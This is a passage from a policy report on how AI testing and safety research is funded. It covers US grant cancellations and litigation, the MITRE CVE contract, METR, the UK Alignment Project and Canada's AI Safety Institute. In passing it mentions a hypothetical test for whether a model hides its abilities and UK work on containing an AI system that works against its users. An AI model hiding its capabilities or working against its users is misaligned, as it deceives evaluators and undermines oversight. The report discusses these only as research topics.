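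An administration can also reduce grants without cancelling any. The Education Department expected to make 25 to 35 new school literacy awards in 2026 and made four, according to Education Week's *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants* (2026). The department has not run some other grant competitions since Trump took office. A research group that misses out on funding this way has no termination letter to challenge.

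### Where the lawsuits go

Whether researchers can get a cancelled grant back depends largely on which court hears their case. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal district courts set aside an agency's decision if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not award damages. The Tucker Act sends claims for more than $10,000 based on a government contract to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to order an agency to restart a project.

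In *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court first considered whether a district court could order the government to pay out cancelled grants. On 4 April 2025 it let the department's cancellation of dozens of education grants stand while the case continued. The majority thought the government would probably succeed in showing that a district court could not order the payments, because the claims for the money looked to them like contract claims.

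In August 2025 the Supreme Court divided over which court should hear a dispute about medical research grants that the National Institutes of Health had cancelled. Four justices would have sent the whole dispute to the Court of Federal Claims, and four would have left it in the district court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, sent the cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims but let the district court review the policy guidance behind the cancellations.

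The researchers may have to bring these two claims one after the other, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a case while another court is considering substantially the same facts. The Congressional Research Service notes that Barrett accepted that this could be inefficient but thought the courts had to follow the system Congress created.

This would be a poor remedy for a small AI testing group. Its scientists need monthly salaries, and a payment years later would not bring back those who had left.

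Researchers have done better when they could show that the government punished their views. In *Thakur v. Trump*, University of California researchers argued that agencies had violated the First Amendment by cancelling their grants because of the viewpoints they expressed. A district court ordered agencies to restore the grants, and the appeals court for the western states largely upheld the order. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026).

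Declining a case does not settle the law for the whole country. Another appeals court had already lifted an injunction against the same two executive orders on diversity programmes, and a third had just heard arguments over Harvard's funding. An AI tester who lost a grant after publishing an unwelcome finding might have a First Amendment claim, but probably would not if the grant ended because officials had moved the work to another agency.

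A group of states won a different argument in Massachusetts in July 2026. The district court held that agencies could not use section 200.340 to end a grant solely because of priorities they had adopted after making the award, which recipients could not have known about when they accepted the money. But the ruling did not restore any funds, as National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026) points out. It may also help future recipients less, because under OMB's proposed rule they would know from the start that the agency could end a grant in its own interest.

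Grant recipients may not get their money even when a court order protects the grant. In November 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to review a ruling that blocked it from cancelling climate grants from a $20 billion programme. Johansson (2026) reported in *EPA climate grants* that the ruling was still in force on 3 December, but a separate agreement kept the funds frozen.

### What happened at the National Science Foundation

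NSF pays for much of the basic research at American universities, including research on AI. On 18 April 2025 it published a statement of priorities and began ending awards that did not fit them. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) lists diversity programmes, environmental justice and misinformation among the affected subjects.

NSF ended grants quickly, by emailing a termination notice to the university's research office and then changing the award's end date. It paid allowable costs up to that date, and the university had 30 days to account for them. Researchers could not appeal to NSF, which reasoned that they had nothing to dispute because it had not accused them of anything. NSF also waived the project outcomes report, the short account of results that researchers normally write for the public.

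By 21 May NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Almost half, 839, came from the directorate for science education. Nearly 300 more were in the social and behavioural sciences, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). That leaves roughly 600 for all other fields, including computing. Nearly 200 of the terminated grants had gone to Harvard, so some researchers may have lost their grants more because of their employer than their subject.

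The district court's first order in the *Thakur* case led NSF to reinstate 114 awards at 45 institutions by 30 June 2025. Across all agencies, the government cut more than $900 million in grants to University of California researchers between January and July, and later restored almost all of it, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

Grant Witness, an independent tracker, estimated in its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) that about $693 million in NSF funding was still lost. That is about half of NSF's earlier total of $1.4 billion, but it doesn't mean that half the money was restored. NSF probably counted the full value of the awards, including money researchers had already spent, while Grant Witness tries to count only what they lost.

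Reinstatement also did not fully make up for the interruption. NSF kept the original end dates, so researchers who had lost weeks or months had to apply for an extension. NSF also had to explain what universities should do if a project's lead scientist had left in the meantime.

AI testing looks fairly safe from this kind of cut while AI is an administration priority, and NSF lists it as one. The exception is work on misinformation, because NSF will not support research aimed at combating it in ways that could infringe on Americans' free speech. In his August order, Trump complained that NSF had paid for "AI-powered social media censorship tools". The UK institute's experiments on how chatbots persuade people might have been a risky subject for an American grant.

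Lawyers for the California researchers said NSF had cancelled projects because their descriptions contained the word "diversity", including one about leaf diversity and aquatic insects. Officials could search for "safety", the word Lutnick dropped from the US institute's name, in the same way and cancel technical work on testing along with the projects they actually opposed.

### MITRE and the list of software flaws

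MITRE, the non-profit that does research for the government, also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that software companies, security firms and intelligence agencies know when they are discussing the same flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it under contract. Like AI testing, the programme has a small group of specialists doing technical work for the public. They had been doing it for 25 years when the contract nearly expired.

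The public learned on 15 April 2025, from a message to a member of the CVE board, that MITRE's contract to run the programme would expire the next day, according to IT Brew's *CISA finds funding for Mitre’s CVE program* (2025). MITRE confirmed that the funding was about to lapse. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared losing the list to tearing the card catalogue out of every library at once, in a post quoted by eSecurity Planet.

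Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA kept the programme running that night by using an option in the contract. The $57.8 million contract allowed an extension to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. The option probably explains why CISA could act so fast, since a new contract would normally take months to arrange. CISA could also have used the option weeks earlier to remove the doubt.

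The programme nearly ended through neglect, and there is little sign that anyone in the administration wanted to end it. A MITRE vice president said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to continue it, which suggests the agency had not set the money aside. Pete Allor, a CVE board member, later said the programme used to compete for whatever was left in CISA's budget.

The scare prompted people to build alternatives within a day. Board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work and make it less dependent on one government. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised system for numbering flaws, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The EU's cybersecurity agency was developing its own system, which it has since launched. VulnCheck, a private company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case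 MITRE stopped issuing them.

By early 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Board members heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Allor understood that CISA would now fund the programme ahead of optional projects. Although he had co-founded the CVE Foundation, he saw less reason to replace the existing system if it could be improved. Some Europeans were still uneasy about depending on one American contract, and had reportedly discussed changing an EU law to refer to European numbers instead of CVE numbers.

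The new contract is secret. MITRE refused to show it to a board member who had asked repeatedly, and a freedom of information request had gone unanswered. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the funding lasts or how easily CISA could end it. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

The CVE case is encouraging for anyone who wants the government to buy outside expertise, because MITRE kept running the list and the government eventually gave it firmer support. But CVE had an unusual advantage, because security teams around the world would have noticed its absence almost immediately. Far fewer people use government reports on AI models, and no comparable rescue followed the halt to CAISI's publications in 2026.

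Funding can also be extended too late to keep all the staff. Education Week describes a Hawaiian education non-profit that received more than 70% of its budget from one federal grant. About 10% of its 200 staff resigned in 2026 as the grant neared its end. The government then agreed to extend the grant temporarily, but only some of those people came back. AI testers would probably leave sooner because they have better job offers.

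### The US institute's outside partners

The US institute has worked with several outside bodies, usually without becoming their main funder. In February 2025 Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, announced that the institute had chosen it as its first outside evaluator. Scale would develop tests with the institute, and developers could have Scale run them and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

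The arrangement could have given the institute more testing capacity than its own staff could provide. It isn't clear whether the government paid Scale, how many models Scale tested, or whether the arrangement survived the institute's change of name that June. The same month, Meta, which develops its own AI models, agreed to buy 49% of Scale, which might then be testing the models of Meta's competitors.

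The institute's partnership with OpenMined began in March 2026. The two are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards. OpenMined makes software that lets someone run an approved analysis on data held by another organisation and see only the result. In AI testing, this could let a developer keep its model private while the government kept its test questions private.

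OpenMined probably receives no federal money for this work. If its research agreement with the institute is standard, the law lets NIST contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not funds. A new administration would then save no grant money by ending the agreement, which may offer some protection. But OpenMined must pay its own staff, so it could lose interest if its donors did.

NIST does pay MITRE for a different project. In December 2025 it announced about $20 million for two centres with MITRE, one on AI in manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from cyberattacks. That is twice what Congress gives the institute in a year. NIST (2026) said in August that it would use the centres for two of its projects in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The centres mostly help people to use AI rather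 than test new models, so they would only partly replace the institute. But they keep people with related skills at an organisation that the government already has a way to pay.

The institute could itself buy more outside work if Congress provides the funding increase requested for 2027. Some of its future test questions and tools may then come from contractors whose work continues only if the government renews their contract options.

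### Evaluators that live on private money

Some of the best-known testers have no government contract to lose. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how well AI agents complete long tasks without help, mainly in software and AI research. It relies on donations and does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits.

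A change of president does not directly affect METR's staff, test tasks or software. METR can keep a team together through an election, and the White House can't order it to stop publishing. It can also hire testers who leave or lose their government jobs, which lets private donors preserve expertise that a later administration can recruit.

METR is in a much weaker position on access than the US institute. A developer decides whether and for how long METR can use a model before release, and whether that access includes the model's full reasoning or a version without safeguards. The US institute's agreements are also voluntary, but a company has more reason to stay on good terms with a government than with a non-profit.

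Access can also come with limits on publishing. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed the findings, but METR, which had avoided depending on officials, could not have published that report over the company's objection.

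METR cannot easily replace the parts of government testing that require secret information. It has no general right to see intelligence about how foreign hackers work, and the law may bar private groups from handling some nuclear information. Government decisions can also indirectly affect its access to models. When the Commerce Department's June 2026 order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, private evaluators presumably lost ordinary access to them along with other customers.

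Donations can also stop if a foundation loses interest or money, and a wealthy donor may have investments in the companies being tested. But these risks aren't tied to elections, so private money can still help a group that also depends on the government.

### A worked example

To compare these arrangements, suppose a hypothetical in-house team starts with 20 people and loses a quarter of its remaining original members each year. After four years, about 6 of them (20 × 0.75⁴) would be left. This annual rate of loss is slightly higher than NIST's in 2025, when about a fifth of its staff left.

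If a contract has a 20% risk of ending in any year, the chance that it lasts four years is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the government signs three such contracts and their risks are independent, the chance that all three end within four years is 0.59³, or 21%, so the chance that at least one lasts is 79%. But if one decision would end all three, the chance that at least one lasts is only 41%.

The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose each contract still has a 20% yearly risk of ending, but half of that risk is shared. Each year there is a 10.6% chance of a decision that ends all three contracts, and each contract has its own 10.6% risk. The chance of getting through four years without the shared decision is 64%. Without that decision, there is a 95% chance that at least one contract survives its own risk. The overall chance that at least one contract lasts four years is therefore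 64% times 95%, or 61%.

| After | Original in-house staff | One contract lasts | At least one of three, independent | At least one of three, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 80% | 99% | 89% |
| 2 years | 11 | 64% | 95% | 79% |
| 3 years | 8 | 51% | 88% | 70% |
| 4 years | 6 | 41% | 79% | 61% |

The staff column assumes that the government keeps the team open, while the contract columns do not count people. If a contractor also had 20 people and lost a quarter of them each year, the average number of original staff still working under the contract after four years would be 0.41 × 6.3, or fewer than three. This calculation is somewhat unfair to contractors, because a large one such as MITRE can move people to other projects and bring them back later.

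The size of an in-house team also depends on hiring. A team that replaced everyone who left would still have 20 people after four years, and the six veterans could have taught the others how the tests work. Under a hiring freeze like the one in 2025, only the six veterans would remain.

The risk of losing grants from several agencies at once is the hardest to estimate, but recent events suggest that it is large. Trump's August 2025 order applied to discretionary grants at every agency that awards them, and NSF cancelled more than 1,700 grants in about five weeks. A testing group with grants from three American agencies may therefore be less secure than it looks. A second funder adds more protection if the same election can't affect its funding decisions, which is true of most private donors and of the British and Canadian bodies that also fund AI research.

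## Outside research funded by Britain and Canada

The UK institute's largest research fund took applications from anywhere in the world, so an American researcher who loses a federal grant can look for money abroad. The institute pays for outside research and employs its own testers. Canada's AI Safety Institute relies much more on outside researchers.

### Three British grant programmes

| Programme | Opened | Total | Each project | Projects | Main partners |
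|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | October 2024 | £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 for a year | 20 | Two public research funders |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Unclear | None named |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 | Governments, companies and charities |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for research on protecting things society depends on, such as banks, hospitals and the power grid, from AI failures or misuse. The government first announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the institute ran them with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, both part of the national funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

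More than 300 groups applied, so fewer than one in 15 succeeded. Twenty grants of £200,000 would use all of the first £4 million. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) also described a second phase, but it isn't clear whether the institute awarded the other £4.5 million.

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, 19 days after the institute was renamed. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply. The fund could support 25 projects at the largest grant size or 100 at the smallest. The UK government wanted research on protecting critical systems from failure and preventing the misuse of AI, topics similar to those of the earlier grants. Over a hundred applications arrived in the first three months, and AISI changed the process after applicants asked for a clearer and faster one.

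The renaming doesn't seem to have interrupted this work. AISI's *Grants* page, published under the new name, lists the 20 Systemic Safety projects as under way and describes the Challenge Fund as serving both safety and security.

British government grants normally let recipients own what they produce and let the government use it free of charge. The institute's terms may differ. Other funders of the Alignment Project can also set their own conditions, so ownership could vary between projects.

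In September 2023 the taskforce that became the institute also announced partnerships with two outside evaluators, the software security company Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which later became METR. It isn't clear what the partnerships cost or how long they lasted. The three grant programmes paid for research, and none was designed to test a particular company's unreleased model.

### The Alignment Project

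The institute opened its largest fund, the Alignment Project, five months after ministers removed "safety" from the institute's name. The fund pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, so the renaming did not end the institute's involvement in long-term safety research.

The fund launched with £15 million and nine backers, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The backers included the British and Canadian institutes, UKRI, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The government invited others to contribute money or computing, or to invest in start-ups.

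The fund attracted far more good proposals than it could pay for. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries. About 100 were very promising, and Irving estimated that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

By February 2026 it had raised another £12 million. Almost half of that came from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries. They averaged about £450,000 each, so about 40 of the promising applications presumably got no funding.

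The research ranged from economics and game theory to cryptography. AISI describes one project that tests whether a different way of training neural networks lets researchers predict what a model will learn and steer it towards safer behaviour. People who do this work gain skills that a government testing team could use, but they do not get practice running its tests.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic put money into a fund run by the institute that tests their models. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money did not influence how projects were selected, but AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Still, OpenAI probably had little say in the first round, because it announced its grant only a day before the government named the winners. A non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy,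 helps administer the grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment*. The money also supports outside researchers rather than the testers' salaries, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

### The second round that did not open

When the government announced the first grants, it said a second round would follow. But by mid-August 2026, three weeks after Andy Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

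AISI gave no reason there, and it may have decided before the move. The reorganisation could have contributed, since Burnham had just abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the funding portal applicants had used. UKRI also faced a reorganisation, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

The loss of staff is at least as likely an explanation. Irving left to start a non-profit research organisation, now called Resolution, with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another alignment non-profit. One co-founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote warmly of the institute and said he was leaving for family reasons, and there is no sign that politics drove him out.

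The fund had 16 named backers in at least three countries by then, so no single election could have cut off all its funding. But they all depended on one small team to find, improve and monitor the projects.

There is no sign that the government cancelled any of the 60 grants. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once recipients have reported on agreed milestones, so a small non-profit must cover its costs while it waits. A late payment during a reorganisation could hurt such a group even if nobody wanted to cut its funding.

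### Why a buyer needs its own experts

The institute's staff are involved well before a grant is signed. In the Alignment Project, each shortlisted applicant worked for four weeks with a "research sponsor", who helped turn an outline into a full proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposal. Once the research started, sponsors could take part in progress reviews. At the end, the Alignment Project's team would check whether the researchers had met their aims.

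Outside research is hard to judge without technical knowledge. Suppose a government pays a university to build a test for whether a model is hiding its abilities. An official with no experience of testing can confirm that the report arrived on time, but probably can't tell whether the test works. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 had trouble with the institutes' tools. A contractor might have missed this and reported a low score, and a government without its own testers might have believed it.

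The 1952 dispute over the battery additive AD-X2 is stronger evidence, because outside work did mislead officials. The National Bureau of Standards could check MIT's findings only because it had its own battery scientists.

In-house experts are less necessary for choosing projects. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the assessment of the Systemic Safety applications, and more than 150 people from outside took part, according to AISI. Research councils use outside assessors in every science, usually without employing specialists in each subject. Outside assessment works well for one-year academic projects, but it would be too slow to decide whether to trust a test result on a model due for release next week.

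A small expert team can also be a poor judge of ideas unlike its own. Irving criticised AI companies for pursuing a narrow range of safety strategies, partly because of "groupthink". Sponsors who help write proposals could narrow a grant programme in the same way. The separate panel and the wide range of subjects among the winners give some protection.

Irving's account of his job also suggests that the institute should keep skilled testers on staff for safeguards that companies already use, and pay outside groups to do less settled research. Developers have already built safeguards against people using AI to make biological weapons, so the institute's testers can try to break them. When the institute began studying how to contain an AI system that works against its users, no developer had a defence in place, and staff had to simulate both the defence and the attack. Alignment is even less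 settled, and it makes sense to pay many outside groups to try different ideas when nobody knows which will work.

Another reason to have in-house experts is that they can advise ministers. In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to help with the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies made at Seoul. A professor on a grant could have given the same advice, but someone would have had to work out quickly whom to ask.

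### Canada's smaller institute

Justin Trudeau's government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is less per year than the US institute's $10 million, and roughly a tenth of the British budget. (The Canadian institute also shortens its name to CAISI, but it has no connection with the American body.)

The Canadian institute supports research in two ways. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, runs a programme for university scientists, which it describes as a "core component" of the institute. The National Research Council, a federal agency, works on projects that the government directs. The council's work keeps some expertise inside the state, though not in a large team devoted to testing new models.

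The institute continued after Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025. It was among the first backers of the Alignment Project that July, and CIFAR was still making awards under the institute's name a year after the change. This was a mild test, because both prime ministers are Liberals and Carney had no obvious reason to undo his party's work. The institute was also only four months old when he took office, so it had few results that anyone could have objected to.

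In February 2026 CIFAR put C$1 million into the Alignment Project for four Canadian projects. Each receives C$165,000 for a year, with computing and expert support and a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year's grants total C$660,000. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, which is more than CIFAR has committed, so some projects will probably end after a year unless it adds money.

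Two of the recipients, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are fellows of Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta. Amii (2026) describes their work as making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure. In March, CIFAR awarded just over C$1 million more for "sociotechnical" problems, which involve people and institutions as well as software.

The Canadian grants are much smaller than the British ones. C$165,000 is roughly £90,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's average grant. That could pay one or two junior researchers, but it would not sustain a laboratory that lost its other funders.

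Canada may have used British expertise as well as the British programme. The UK institute's alignment team had already read the applications from 42 countries, so CIFAR could choose among proposals that specialists had examined. This arrangement is inexpensive for a country with a small institute. But because Canada relied on the British programme, the closure of the second round in London also left Canadian researchers with one fewer place to apply.

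### Skills outside government, access inside it

British and Canadian grants keep people working on AI safety in universities and non-profits, where their findings are harder to suppress than a government team's. The UK institute asked Alignment Project applicants to explain how they would share their results, while its own staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. However, a hostile government could let a one-year grant lapse.

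Grants help much less with access to models. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, which are enough for many experiments on released systems but don't give researchers an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The Indian Express reported that Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing in April 2026, so the Canadian institute evidently didn't get it. Having its own testers hasn't guaranteed Britain access either, as it found with Mythos 5.1 in September.

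When Irving left Google DeepMind for the institute, he believed most of the safety work he would have wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take". Some studies do need a company's full computing power or a complete view of the model's internal workings, but he came to think that independent researchers could do far more without such access than he had assumed. This is a good argument for grants in alignment, where much of the work is theoretical, but a weaker one for grants in cybersecurity, where officials want to know what the newest model can do.

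Grants are also slow. The Challenge Fund allowed up to ten weeks between an application and a decision, plus two more before work began. The Alignment Project planned at least 14 weeks between opening and its first decisions. By comparison, the UK institute's own testers published their findings on Mythos in under a week. A government could shorten the wait by agreeing contracts in advance with evaluators who stay on call.

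Resolution's founders expect it to become harder for outsiders to get access to models. They think developers may refuse to share their most advanced models with independent groups that haven't spent heavily on security, and that a company may not always be free to decide who gets a model. Only months earlier, these scientists worked on a government team that had early access to models.

Irving agreed to stay on as an adviser and offered to help the institute recruit experienced researchers. But Resolution is building its main office in Berkeley, California, with some staff working remotely from London and elsewhere. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, which is more than the UK institute spends in a year. If a later British government wanted those scientists back, it would have to compete with an employer that could match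 its resources and was not bound by civil service pay scales.
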